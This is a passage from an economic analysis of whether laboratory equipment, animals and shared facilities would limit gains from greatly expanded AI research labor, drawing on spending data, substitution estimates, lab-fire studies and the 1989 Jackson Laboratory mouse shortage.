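University accounts also omit equipment that scientists use but their universities don't own. National laboratories run X-ray sources, reactors and particle accelerators for visiting researchers, and NCSES surveys these federally funded centers separately. The centers spent $23.5 billion on research in fiscal 2020, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026), compared with $86.4 billion at universities. Some of them design nuclear weapons, so university scientists use only part of what the money buys.

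A single specialty can require a lot of capital. According to Gibbons, the federal government put $905 million into new university research space in fiscal 2014 and 2015, and over 60 percent of it went to the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams at Michigan State University, where physicists make and study short-lived atomic nuclei. That share, more than $540 million, is over twice what all American universities spent on physics equipment in fiscal 2024, but none of it counts as equipment spending because it paid for construction.

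Spreading the $540 million over 20 years would raise equipment's share in physics only from 7.7 to about 8.5 percent, but the scientists who need the beams depend on the machine far more than that average suggests. If 1,000 of them share it, the federal contribution alone comes to more than $540,000 each. Thousands of physicists around the world similarly rely on the Large Hadron Collider.

Companies are a bigger omission from the university figures. They employ 144,650 doctoral scientists whose main work is research, slightly more than universities do. Their capital needs must vary at least as widely as those of university departments, since a chip maker needs clean rooms and a software company needs little beyond computers. The share of a third or more that Growiec and colleagues use covers company research, but it is weaker evidence about laboratories than a set of accounts would be.

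### Three percent or forty-one

If scientists can't work without laboratories, it is puzzling that universities spend 3 percent of their research money on equipment while growth economists use a share ten times as high. Most of the gap comes from what each side counts. Growth models put everything physical into one term, and the university figure covers only expensive movable objects. Adding the rest gives an upper estimate:

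```
equipment                         $3.6 billion
other direct costs               $25.5 billion
buildings and major repairs       $6.9 billion a year
all physical inputs              $36.0 billion
salaries, wages and benefits     $51.5 billion
share = 36.0 / (36.0 + 51.5) = 41 percent
```

This is too high because it includes airfares, tuition and consultants, which are not physical inputs. Fees for AI services would probably also go into other direct costs, as computer fees do now. A university that replaced some of its staff with AI could then appear to depend more on laboratories. Anyone who uses research budgets to test how well thinking replaces equipment will have to separate out those fees first.

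The full physical share is between 3 and 41 percent, and it must differ by field. Most of a mathematician's other direct costs are probably travel and tuition, while a biologist's include enzymes, mice and sequencing. Biology's equipment share is average, but its full physical share is probably well above average.

Funding rules may also keep the equipment share low. Agencies often pay for large instruments through separate competitions, such as the National Science Foundation's Major Research Instrumentation grants, and a laboratory can't always spend salary money on a microscope. If laboratories would buy more equipment without these rules, their spending understates how much they value it.

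### Which fields are most exposed

The table below applies the growth formula to these shares, assuming a thousand times the research labor and no additional physical inputs. The output columns show multiples of the starting level, and s is the elasticity of substitution. The top three rows count only equipment as a physical input and treat all other spending as labor.

| Share used | Output, s = 0.75 | Output, s = 0.5 | Ceiling, s = 0.5 |
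|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (health sciences, equipment only) | 709 | 69 | 74 |
| 3.1% (all fields, equipment only) | 481 | 32 | 33 |
| 8.7% (materials engineering, equipment only) | 177 | 11 | 12 |
| 41% (all fields, upper estimate) | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The gain depends more on what is counted than on the field. At s = 0.75, the gain in materials engineering is a quarter of that in health research, while the gain under the upper estimate is a fiftieth of that when only equipment is counted.

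When only equipment is counted, materials engineering is the most exposed field, followed by chemistry and physics. At s = 0.75, the thousandfold increase in labor would bring gains of 188 times in chemistry and 207 times in physics. If instruments were the only scarce input and s were that high, AI labor could grow enormously before equipment held it back much. In materials engineering, the same increase would raise equipment's share of the value of research from 9 to 49 percent, so a university would gain a great deal from each new furnace or microscope.

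Biology is hard to place because its gain is 474 times if only equipment is scarce, but about 10 times if its full physical share is near 41 percent. The lower figure assumes that reagents, animals and rooms all stay fixed, though reagents are usually easy to buy. Animal space is more likely to be a lasting limit, since it has grown by well under 1 percent a year since 2007. Agricultural research needs the most room per person, even without counting the fields where scientists grow trial crops.

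The table understates how exposed health research is, even though it shows the field as the least exposed. Clinical trials spend much of their money on nurses, doctors and coordinators, whose pay the formula counts as labor, but AI that can do only cognitive work can't draw a patient's blood. Trials also depend on patients, whom the accounts leave out.

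## Estimates of how well researchers can replace research capital

Predicting the gain from AI labor with the growth formula requires both the elasticity of substitution and the share of spending that goes to physical inputs. Economists disagree even more about the elasticity than about the share. Their estimates of the elasticity for research range from about zero to 2.6, so they don't agree on whether output has a ceiling.

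### Fifty years of American research

The range of 0.7 to 0.8 in earlier sections comes from Growiec and colleagues, who studied the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured new ideas by patent applications, and labor by the total hours worked by people in scientific and technical occupations, using data from a monthly household survey. For research capital, they used investment figures from the national accounts. Over the period, patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a year, research capital by 3.4 percent and researchers by 2.1 percent.

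These growth rates alone do not give the elasticity, so Growiec and colleagues also looked at how spending divided between the two inputs, which depends on the elasticity. But the productivity of each input also changes, and a faster microscope has the same effect as extra equipment. Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden showed that researchers can't separate the elasticity from such changes using one history of inputs, outputs and prices unless they assume something about how productivity changed. Growiec and colleagues tried several assumptions.

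| Assumed path of productivity | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Same steady growth for researchers and capital | 0.84 |
| Growth for researchers only, at a changing rate | 2.53 |
| Separate steady growth for each | 0.74 |
| Separate growth for each, at changing rates | 0.99 |
| Steady growth for researchers, waves for capital | 0.79 |
| The same, with capital's share also estimated | 0.76 |

They prefer the two versions with waves, which fit the data much better than the others. The margins of error for these two are small, about 0.02 and 0.06, but they leave out uncertainty about whether the assumed path is right. Other measures of ideas gave similar results. The elasticity was about 0.6 when productivity growth replaced patents, and between 0.5 and 0.8 in the better-fitting versions with highly cited patents.

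Patents are a reasonable measure of research output. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched US patents to company records from 1977 to 2021 and found that growth in a company's patents predicts growth in its sales per worker as well as it did decades ago. They also found that manufacturers' share of patenting fell from a majority in the 1970s to less than a third by the 2010s. An elasticity estimated for the whole country therefore mixes laboratory research with a growing amount of work in software and services.

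### Salaries inside the capital series

A more serious problem is that Growiec and colleagues' measure of capital is not based on purchases of instruments. They add up research investment from the national accounts year by year and subtract 15 percent of the stock each year for wear and obsolescence. *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* explains that the current accounting standard treats all research spending as investment that creates knowledge assets, and lists machinery and buildings separately. Statisticians value the knowledge assets largely by what the research cost, and salaries are a large part of that cost.

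The series is also too large to consist of instruments alone. A stock that depreciates by 15 percent a year but still grows by 3.4 percent is worth about five and a half years of research spending. By the estimates in the previous section, the instruments at American universities are worth less than three months of the universities' research spending. Even with all research buildings included at full replacement cost, the total is only about three years of spending.

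The supposed capital series also looks like a research budget, because it grew almost exactly as fast as total research spending, which rose by 3.3 percent a year after inflation. Spending per researcher rises whenever pay rises, even if laboratories buy nothing new, and researchers' pay rose by 0.8 percent a year. Those pay increases could account for up to two-thirds of the gap between 3.4 and 2.1 percent, though the price index for research investment probably removes some of this effect.

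The labor series also has problems. The main text counts health professionals, including dentists and chiropractors, as research labor, but an appendix describes a narrower group that excludes them. Both versions include computer support specialists. Computer and mathematical occupations grew from almost no jobs in the late 1960s to around 4 percent of employment by the late 2000s, so much of the growth in "researchers" is growth in computing jobs.

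The estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 describes how well today's technical workers can replace the accumulated results of past research spending. It doesn't measure how well a biologist can replace a microscope, and using it for that could err in either direction. If new researchers can't easily redo decades of earlier work, the two inputs will look hard to substitute even where instruments are easy to replace. But salaries appear in both series, which tends to keep the ratio of their costs steady and push the estimate toward 1. Checking against other databases doesn't help, because those also count research spending as an asset. The value of 0.75 in the worked table is still a useful middle case, but it isn't a measurement for laboratories.

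### Which input has been scarce

Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labor. These inputs exclude salaries, so his measure should avoid the main problem in the capital series. It is still broader than equipment because it includes supplies and outside services.

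The method, called growth accounting, multiplies the growth of each input by its share in producing ideas. Suppose labor has a share of 60 percent and everything else has 40 percent. If the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year and the other inputs by 5 percent, then:

```
contribution of labor = 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%
contribution of other inputs = 0.4 × 5% = 2.0%
share due to other inputs = 2.0 / 2.6 = 77%
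```

The inputs in this example are invented to show how the method works. The other inputs contributed 77 percent because they grew five times as fast as the number of researchers. A 1 percent increase in researchers still adds more than a 1 percent increase in everything else, so the 77 percent doesn't mean that researchers matter little.

Ekerdt also checked whether the result only reflects the country spending a larger share of its income on research. He found a similar pattern in a model where that share stays constant. In that model, spending on equipment and supplies grows with the whole economy, while the number of researchers grows only with the population.

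He also estimated the elasticity, and his results favor complements. If the elasticity is below 1 and the other inputs grow faster than the workforce, researchers gradually become the scarce input and growth in ideas slows. Growiec and colleagues also find complements but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about scarcity. They estimate that researchers' productivity rose by 1.1 percent a year, which brings effective labor growth to about 3.2 percent. The productivity of capital fluctuated but fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percent on average, so effective capital grew by only about 2 percent.

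If Ekerdt is right, AI labor would first relieve a shortage of researchers, and laboratories could absorb a good deal of it before equipment became the limit. The results of Growiec and colleagues suggest instead that equipment is already scarce, so adding AI labor would help less from the start. Their evidence is weaker on this point because their capital series includes salaries. But Ekerdt's category is so broad that plentiful supplies could hide a shortage of instruments.

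### Companies that spend more on equipment

*The Role of Research Equipment for Firm Innovation* (Lindbjerg, Simeth and Grimpe, 2023) followed 1,416 Danish companies from 2007 to 2016. It used a government survey in which companies divide their research spending among staff, other running costs, buildings and equipment, and compared each company's equipment share with its sales of new products a year later.

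Sales of new products rose with the equipment share until it reached about 30 percent of the research budget, then fell. This would be expected if research needs both inputs, because a company with a fixed budget can overspend on either. If the elasticity were exactly 1, the best share would equal equipment's weight in the formula, so a peak at 30 percent would give a weight of 0.3 for equipment alone. Universities spend a far smaller share on equipment, 3 percent.

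The peak is uncertain, however, because 95 percent of the companies were below it. Its position depends mostly on a few unusual companies and on the shape of the curve that Lindbjerg and colleagues fitted. They also warn that the result isn't causal. A company that expects a successful product may buy equipment to develop it, so the equipment would appear to have caused the success. If nearly every company really did underspend, it would also be odd that competition had not corrected this.

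Companies that spent more on equipment had a larger proportion of researchers with doctorates, and Lindbjerg and colleagues found no sign that equipment replaced technicians. Both results suggest that equipment and skilled thinking complement each other. But the first may only mean that better equipment attracts better researchers, which is how Lindbjerg and colleagues interpret it. The benefits of spending on equipment also appeared only in smaller companies, in those behind their industry and in industries with high staff turnover.

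### Machine learning, where computers are the equipment

Machine learning researchers test ideas on computers, and computing power is easier to measure than the services of a microscope. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected results on 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured how much each model improved on the usual benchmark models of its time, then related the improvement to the computing power used and the skill of the model's authors. They estimated skill with a neural network trained to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' records.

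In their combined data, 1 percent more computing went with 0.145 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more skill with 0.278 percent. In a competitive market, a company would divide its spending in the same proportion:

```
computing's share = 0.145 / (0.145 + 0.278) = 34%
```

Besiroglu and colleagues' six estimates of the capital share range from 29 to 44 percent. They contrast this with most American science and engineering, where equipment's share is less than 20 percent, and with Belgian companies, where another study found a capital share below 15 percent.

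Their calculation assumes an elasticity of 1. To check this, they added a term to the equation that should be zero if the elasticity is 1, and the resulting elasticity estimates clustered tightly around 1. The check relies on an approximation that is accurate only near 1, so it can show that the assumption suits these models but not what would happen if labor became vastly more abundant than computing. The data also cover only published models, so they would leave out researchers who ran out of computing before they had a result.

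Whitfill and Wu instead used prices, estimating how much computing per employee rose at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. One version of their estimate treats computing power as the input. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, on the theory that research on large models requires large experiments. The table gives their elasticities and some of their checks.

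| Data used | Input: computing power | Input: frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative, so the estimates in the right-hand column are effectively zero, meaning no substitution. Both columns come from the same companies, whose spending shifted from salaries toward computing. If the input is defined as computing power, its price fell while its share of spending rose, which happens only when the elasticity is above 1. If the input is defined as a frontier-scale experiment, its price rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. Its share of spending also rose, which in this case happens only when the elasticity is below 1.

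The data are too thin to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no figures for how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company and year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could therefore be badly wrong. Their other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, from above 1 to below it, when they changed how they calculated computing prices. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is also compatible with exactly 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu coauthored, called these results inconclusive.

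Estimates for laboratory science also depend on what economists count. Sequencing has become far cheaper per letter of DNA, so a laboratory that needs a fixed amount of data can now get it for very little. But if reviewers and rivals expect ever-larger studies, the cost of a competitive experiment may not have fallen at all. An economist would therefore find sequencing easy to substitute for researchers when counting letters of DNA, but could find it hard to substitute when counting competitive experiments.

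*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure of 0.61 for how easily AI's output on some research tasks can make up for too little human work on others. The paper's model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so the figure doesn't measure how well researchers can replace equipment.

### From small changes to a thousandfold one

Even a perfect estimate from the past would come from much smaller changes than the ones AI could bring. By Growiec and colleagues' figures, research capital grew about 5.5-fold over 51 years and researchers 2.9-fold, so capital per researcher not quite doubled. Putting this growth into the formula, with capital's share at one-third and no change in productivity, gives nearly the same answer for very different elasticities:

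| Elasticity | Output after the 51 years of growth | Output after a thousandfold rise in labor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 459 |

Over half a century of growth, predicted research output differs by only about 7 percent between the lowest and highest elasticities, but after a thousandfold rise in labor it differs by a factor of 150. Actual patent applications grew about fivefold, more than predicted at any of these elasticities, so changes in productivity have to explain the rest. A small error in the assumed productivity path can therefore hide a large difference in the elasticity. Cost shares are more informative than output, but Growiec and colleagues' estimates still range from 0.74 to 2.53 depending on the assumed path.

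The change was also in the opposite direction. Capital per researcher rose, whereas a thousandfold increase in AI labor would cut it to a thousandth. Nothing in the record shows how scientists would work with a thousandth of the usual equipment. They might find ways around the shortage, or they might reach a point where more planning doesn't help unless they can take a measurement.

The elasticity may also change as researchers replace capital. Economists have argued about whether it is constant even in ordinary production, where they have far better data. Estimates for capital and labor in *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) run from 0.41 to 0.75. *A Production Function with Variable Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (2019) reports that two groups of economists analyzed the same American data in the 1960s and 1970s, and one assumed a constant elasticity while the other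 concluded that it varied. The equation fitted in the 2019 paper has an elasticity that rises toward 0.784.

The historical figures also reflect physical lab work. The survey included technicians, and many of the scientists prepared their own samples and ran their own instruments. AI that does no physical work should therefore replace equipment less well than these figures suggest.

The elasticity of substitution between research labor and capital is usually higher in the long run. In the short run, a laboratory has to use the instruments, rooms and methods it already has, and extra thinking may do little to get more from a fully booked microscope. Over ten or twenty years, scientists can redesign their experiments, choose different questions and invent instruments that make use of abundant analysis. If physical inputs start at a third of spending and their quantity stays fixed, a thousandfold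 rise in labor yields 3 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, but 53 times at 0.9. Statistics that combine yearly fluctuations with a 51-year trend mix the short-run and long-run elasticities.

If AI labor grows a thousandfold within a few years, the short-run value will apply first. AI agents might shorten the adjustment by redesigning experiments faster than people could, but new instruments would still have to be manufactured and tested.

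The existing estimates are good enough to forecast the effect of doubling research labor, because the elasticity of substitution matters little at that scale. If research labor grows tenfold while capital stays fixed, and capital's initial share is one-third, output rises 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6-fold with an elasticity of 2. For larger increases, the forecast depends mainly on the elasticity chosen. Most of the evidence outside machine learning favors a value below 1, though none of it measures instruments cleanly.

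Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better method for AI companies, which is to randomly assign extra staff and computing to research teams and compare the results. AI agents make such trials far more informative, because a company could not give a team a hundred times its usual staff but could give it a hundred times as many agents and leave its equipment unchanged. A trial of a few months would still measure only the short-run elasticity, because the team would have no time to rebuild its laboratory around the agents.

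## What happens when scientists lose or gain equipment

The effect of equipment is hard to isolate in national statistics because equipment per scientist changes slowly, and usually alongside funding, pay and research topics. A laboratory fire destroys equipment suddenly, while the scientists keep their training and ideas. Comparing scientists who had a fire with similar scientists who didn't therefore shows more directly what equipment contributes.

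### A hundred accidents

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, made this comparison for accidents between 1980 and 2012. They found 296 events by searching news archives, incident reports and the published diary of a militant animal rights group. They excluded events that did trivial damage, hurt researchers or may have resulted from carelessness, since careless scientists might publish less anyway. To find out who had lost what, they emailed about 16,000 scientists and received 1,475 answers. This gave them enough detail on 102 fires, floods, equipment failures, acts of vandalism and similar events, which damaged the laboratories of 244 scientists in the sample.

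They paired each of these laboratory heads with a scientist at another institution who worked in the same area, was at a similar career stage and had published a similar amount, for a total of 488 scientists. They then compared how output changed in the two groups. For example, if the affected scientists went from 4.0 papers a year to 3.5 while their matches went from 4.0 to 4.2, the estimated effect would be a loss of 0.7 papers a year, because without the accident the affected scientists would probably have reached 4.2 too.

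Before the accidents, the two groups' output moved together. Afterward the affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers, or about 0.62 fewer a year. When each paper is weighted by its journal's influence, the drop was 18 percent. The gap showed no sign of closing after 20 years. The number of papers in the most-cited 5 percent fell by about 28 percent, twice the fall in the less-cited half.

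An accident might also hurt a scientist's work through stress, a damaged reputation or the loss of collaborators. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found little sign of this. Other researchers cited the affected scientists' earlier papers as often as before, and the number of coauthors per paper hardly changed. Scientists in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage did not publish less. In most fields, the last author of a paper heads the laboratory and provides the space and materials, while the first author did most of the work. Affected scientists published 18 percent fewer papers as last author but no fewer as first author. Some stopped publishing or moved to lower-ranked institutions, but leaving them out gave similar results.

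### Generic and specialized capital

Baruffaldi and Gaessler divide research capital into two kinds. *Generic capital* is anything a laboratory can buy, from benches to niche instruments with few suppliers. *Specialized capital* is equipment and material that scientists have made for one line of research, such as a home-built instrument or a genetically engineered animal.

A 1993 fire at a medical center in Dallas destroyed mostly generic equipment. It did $800,000 of damage to a room that about 15 research groups used, and one of the biggest losses was a $160,000 machine for recording radioactive material in cells. Officials expected a delay of at least two months. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, cost about $4 million, but one scientist there said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Much of the data survived on computers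 in another part of the building.

About 40 percent of the affected laboratories lost only generic capital. Fewer than 10 percent lost only specialized capital, and the rest lost both. The table gives the change in journal-weighted publications for several groups.

| Scientists | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Same department, no damage | +8% |
| Damage under $100,000 | −8% |
| Damage of $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
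| Damage of $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| Damage of $10 million or more | −21% |
| Lost only generic capital | −6% |
| Lost some specialized capital | −24% |

The changes for undamaged laboratories, for damage under $100,000 and for generic losses are too small to distinguish from zero. Scientists who lost only generic capital suffered more than the others in the first two years, but then caught up. Insurance or their university often paid for replacements. Scientists who lost specialized capital didn't catch up, and more of their later papers were on subjects new to them.

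Iranian missiles hit Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025. According to CTech's *Weizmann Institute rebuilds after Iranian missile strike* (2026), the institute had repaired most of its 77 damaged buildings within nine months, but it couldn't recover the research and data it had lost. A cancer researcher there told The Jerusalem Post that devices could be replaced, but not the tumor samples gathered over five years from patients in several countries.

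### When the lost equipment was already out of date

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the lasting harm with a model of one scientist's career. She starts with a new laboratory, whose generic equipment slowly falls behind the state of the art, and she divides her time between building specialized capital and producing results:

```
specialized capital built per year = share of time spent building × generic equipment
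results per year = share of time left × value of the topic × (specialized capital)^β
```

A scientist's best plan is to build specialized capital first and produce results afterward. If the equipment and the topic both lose about 10 percent of their value each year, and β is 0.5, so that doubling her specialized capital raises results by 41 percent, she should build for about four years. If a fire destroys everything she has built in year ten, she builds for another four years, but with equipment that is only 37 percent as good as new. She rebuilds only 37 percent of her old specialized capital, and her results stay 39 percent below what they would have been without the fire.

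With an entirely new laboratory, she could rebuild all of it in the same four years. This makes the lack of recovery in the data somewhat puzzling, because many scientists received money or replacements after their accidents. Perhaps the help was only partial. Many may also have had too little of their careers left to start again, since they had published their first paper 22 years earlier on average. Some of what they lost was also impossible to rebuild.

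Specialized capital also makes it harder for a scientist to change topics. Even as her topic becomes less fruitful, switching to a better one may not be worth the years of rebuilding. After a fire she has to rebuild anyway, so she may as well choose the best topic available. Baruffaldi and Gaessler used the age of the laboratory as a rough measure of how outdated its contents were. Among scientists who lost specialized capital, those in newer laboratories published 33 percent less afterward, while those in older ones published 16 percent less and changed topics more. One scientist, forced out of plant physiology at 59, called the new direction "vastly rewarding".

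Losing outdated generic equipment in a fire can even raise a scientist's output. Scientists in the oldest third of laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf items published about 63 percent more afterward. This group must be small, since only about 100 scientists lost nothing but generic equipment, and some of them also moved into better buildings. But if the gain is anywhere near that size, these laboratories should have replaced their equipment long before. That fits the suspicion that funding rules keep universities from buying as many instruments as their scientists could use.

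These comparisons between groups are weaker evidence than the main result, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge. Laboratory age was not random, and the heads of old laboratories may have recovered better because they were more senior or better connected.

### Dismissals and bombs

An earlier study of German and Austrian universities, Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), seems to point the other way. It compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much output typically varies), and the drop persisted. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

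The two figures allow a rough estimate of the weight of facilities in research. As in growth accounting, the harm from a small loss is the size of the loss times that input's share, whatever the elasticity of substitution. If losing a tenth of the scientists did four times as much harm as losing a tenth of the facilities, then:

```
share of facilities = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 20 percent
```

This share for facilities falls between the 3 percent that American universities report spending on equipment and the upper estimate of 41 percent for all physical inputs. It would be higher if the dismissed scientists had been typical, but they included stars, and Waldinger found that losing a star did much more harm because stars attract other successful scientists.

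Much of the apparent conflict with the accident study arises because Waldinger studied departments, and a department can recover even if some of its members never do. Suppose fire damages three of a department's ten laboratories, and the heads of those three each publish 16 percent less for the rest of their careers. The department's output falls by less than 5 percent, which is hard to detect. As those scientists retire, their successors arrive with new equipment and build specialized capital of their own.

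The harm also depends on whether what was lost can be replaced. Universities could largely replace the buildings and equipment that bombs destroyed, and replaceable losses in the modern accidents also did no lasting harm. Losing specialized capital is more like losing the dismissed scientists, because it takes particular people years to build and can't be bought. The studies don't show whether people or equipment matter more in a modern laboratory, because Baruffaldi and Gaessler left out accidents that killed or seriously injured researchers.

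### The mouse shortage of 1989

In most of these accidents, scientists could borrow from undamaged laboratories nearby. A shortage across a whole field is closer to what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers everywhere. One such shortage followed a fire on May 10, 1989, at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which bred mice with known genes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crisis Over Shortage of Mice*, the laboratory had been selling 40,000 mice a week, a fifth of all American laboratory mice.

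The 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory killed about 400,000 mice. Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler report in *Fire and Mice* (2020) that production capacity fell to 41 percent of its earlier level. For strains that only the Jackson Laboratory sold, this was like having 2.4 times as many researchers share the original supply. The Mayo Clinic had to postpone tests of an arthritis drug. The laboratory's director, Kenneth Paigen, estimated that the shortage slowed or stopped research projects worth $600 million to $700 million, according to the Associated Press article *2 Years After Fire, Producer of Rare Research Mice Is Back* (1991). That figure is the cost of the affected projects, many of which were only delayed.

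Baruffaldi and colleagues compared 43 mouse strains in short supply with 44 that remained available. The number of papers using the scarce strains fell and did not recover when production did. Preliminary results for individual customers show that those waiting for mice published less, especially if they could not substitute another strain, and moved toward topics new to them.

These mice were generic capital, since anyone could order them from a catalog, but the shortage still changed research for years, probably because it lasted so long. An insurer can replace an incubator in a few months, but a researcher who faces a wait of a year or more will start again with another strain and may see no reason to go back. But the paper counts probably exaggerate the harm to science, because each researcher who switched from a scarce strain to a plentiful one widened the gap in papers between the two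 groups.

The recovery also shows how fast physical capacity can grow in an emergency. By August 1991 the laboratory was back to 90 percent of its earlier production, having grown about 40 percent a year from the low point. That is twice the rate in the earlier example of laboratories expanding alongside AI labor. But rebuilding is easier than expanding. The Jackson Laboratory already had trained staff and waiting customers, and Congress authorized $20 million for a new building. The laboratory had also kept a few animals or frozen embryos of each strain elsewhere, so it lost no strain permanently.

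### Cheaper and more widely shared materials

Studies of gains are scarcer than studies of losses. One of the best, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), is also about mice. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that loosened intellectual property restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice, which made them cheaper for academics to use. The paper compares later research using these mice with later research using engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover.

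Research using the cheaper mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists tried more varied lines of work. The published version adds that the agreements drew in new researchers and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as one might fear if inventors could charge less for them. Lower prices brought more people to work with the material, so in this case researchers and materials were complements in the everyday sense. The agreements changed only the terms of access, so some shortages of research materials have legal causes, and governments can end them without building anything.

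Baruffaldi and Gaessler also mention a 2011 study by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, which found that biological resource centers encourage follow-up research. These centers store living materials such as cell lines and send them to other scientists. Depositing a cell line in one turns a scientist's specialized capital into something any laboratory can order. But being the only holder of a useful material is an advantage, so Baruffaldi and Gaessler think scientists need some reward for sharing.

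### What AI labor could rebuild

Specialized capital is largely built from research time, which AI could make abundant. In the model of the scientist's career, a scientist with a new laboratory and ten times as much research time would rebuild four years of specialized capital in about four months. But the model treats all time spent building capital as the same and assumes that ten researchers can share one laboratory without getting in one another's way.

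Specialized capital takes a long time to build for different reasons. One scientist in the accident study lost six one-of-a-kind instruments that a team had developed over six years. Much of that time must have gone into design, software and troubleshooting, which AI agents could speed up, though somebody would still have to make and align the parts. Others lost animals that laboratories had spent five or ten years engineering to mimic human diseases. An agent might plan better crosses, and robots could look after more cages, but each generation still has to mature before it can breed.

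No amount of labor can replace some losses. After a flood, one scientist lost DNA and RNA samples from critically endangered species. Another lost 25,000 vials of fish eggs, most of them on loan from foreign laboratories, in a 1985 fire. A new collection could show what lives in the sea now but not what lived there then. The Weizmann researcher's tumor samples also can't be replaced, because doctors can't take them again from the same patients at the same stage of disease.

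Cheap labor could also help guard against losses. Robots could copy strains, split samples and store the duplicates elsewhere, as the Jackson Laboratory did with its mice. Duplicates would also let more researchers use a material at the same time, as long as it can be grown or divided.

### Losing equipment and adding researchers

Scientists publish 24 percent less after losing specialized capital in accidents, which might seem to suggest that AI researchers without laboratories would achieve little. In the growth formula, losing equipment is exactly linked to adding researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so a laboratory that loses half its equipment produces half as much as it would with all its equipment and twice the researchers. The table shows this for a laboratory where physical inputs start at 30 percent of spending and output starts at 1.

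| Elasticity of substitution | Half the equipment | Twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.62 |

Halving the equipment lowers output by 19 to 23 percent across the three elasticities, so even a perfectly measured accident would be hardly more useful than the historical record for determining which elasticity is right. It would be more useful for estimating the share of physical inputs. If that share were 3 percent, halving the equipment would lower output by only 2 or 3 percent, far less than the affected scientists lost.

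A 3 percent share is too low partly because university accounts record the years a scientist spends breeding a strain as salary. Some salaries therefore do pay for capital, which partly excuses Growiec and colleagues for including salaries in their measure of research capital.

Losing equipment differs from adding AI researchers in ways the formula leaves out, so evidence from losses could overstate or understate how much equipment would limit AI researchers. A scientist who loses the only copy of a strain loses everything it made possible, while a second copy might have added little, so a loss can exaggerate the value of having more. An extra AI researcher also joins a laboratory with its strains and instruments intact and can use them from the first day. On the other hand, a scientist can borrow a colleague's microscope after a fire, but borrowing won't work if every laboratory has gained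 a hundred agents and wants more microscope time at once.

The accidents also do not show how scientists would work with a thousandth of their normal equipment, because even those who lost nearly everything could usually buy new incubators and microscopes.

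## Shared facilities with more applicants than time

More than nine in ten proposals for time on the James Webb Space Telescope failed in the latest completed round. Astronomers who are turned down have no equivalent telescope to use instead, whereas a scientist who loses a microscope in a laboratory fire can often borrow one from a neighbor. Astronomers therefore already have far more good ideas than instrument time to test them, and AI could create the same situation in other fields.

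### How facilities divide their time

Observatories with large telescopes usually invite proposals once or twice a year. In a proposal, astronomers explain their scientific question, list their targets and request a number of hours. Other astronomers rank the proposals, and the observatory accepts them from the top of the list until the hours run out.

*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes how proposals were chosen for the Webb observing year that began in July 2026. About 550 astronomers reviewed 2,855 proposals without knowing who had written them. For requests of up to 20 hours, reviewers submitted grades without meeting. For most requests between 20 and 130 hours, panels graded every proposal, then met online to discuss roughly the top third. Two committees met in person to judge the largest requests. The panels also looked for proposals that would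 produce nearly the same science.

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator whose electrons give off intense X-rays, often for thirty or more experimental stations at once. Panels usually allocate time on each station in eight-hour shifts. Users bring their samples and work day and night for a few days. Neutron sources run similarly, with a reactor or an accelerator supplying many instruments. X-ray lasers make much brighter and shorter pulses but can serve only a few experiments at a time. Many of these facilities set aside some time for urgent requests, as do the larger electron microscopy centers. Some also let several laboratories apply jointly for a block of time and divide it.

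### Hours requested and hours available

The *oversubscription ratio* is the time requested on a facility divided by the time available. In Webb's latest round, astronomers requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009. They requested more than 37,000 hours on the main array of the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio dishes in Chile, according to *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026) from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an ALMA partner. Japan's national observatory NAOJ, another partner, puts the time on offer at 4,300 hours.

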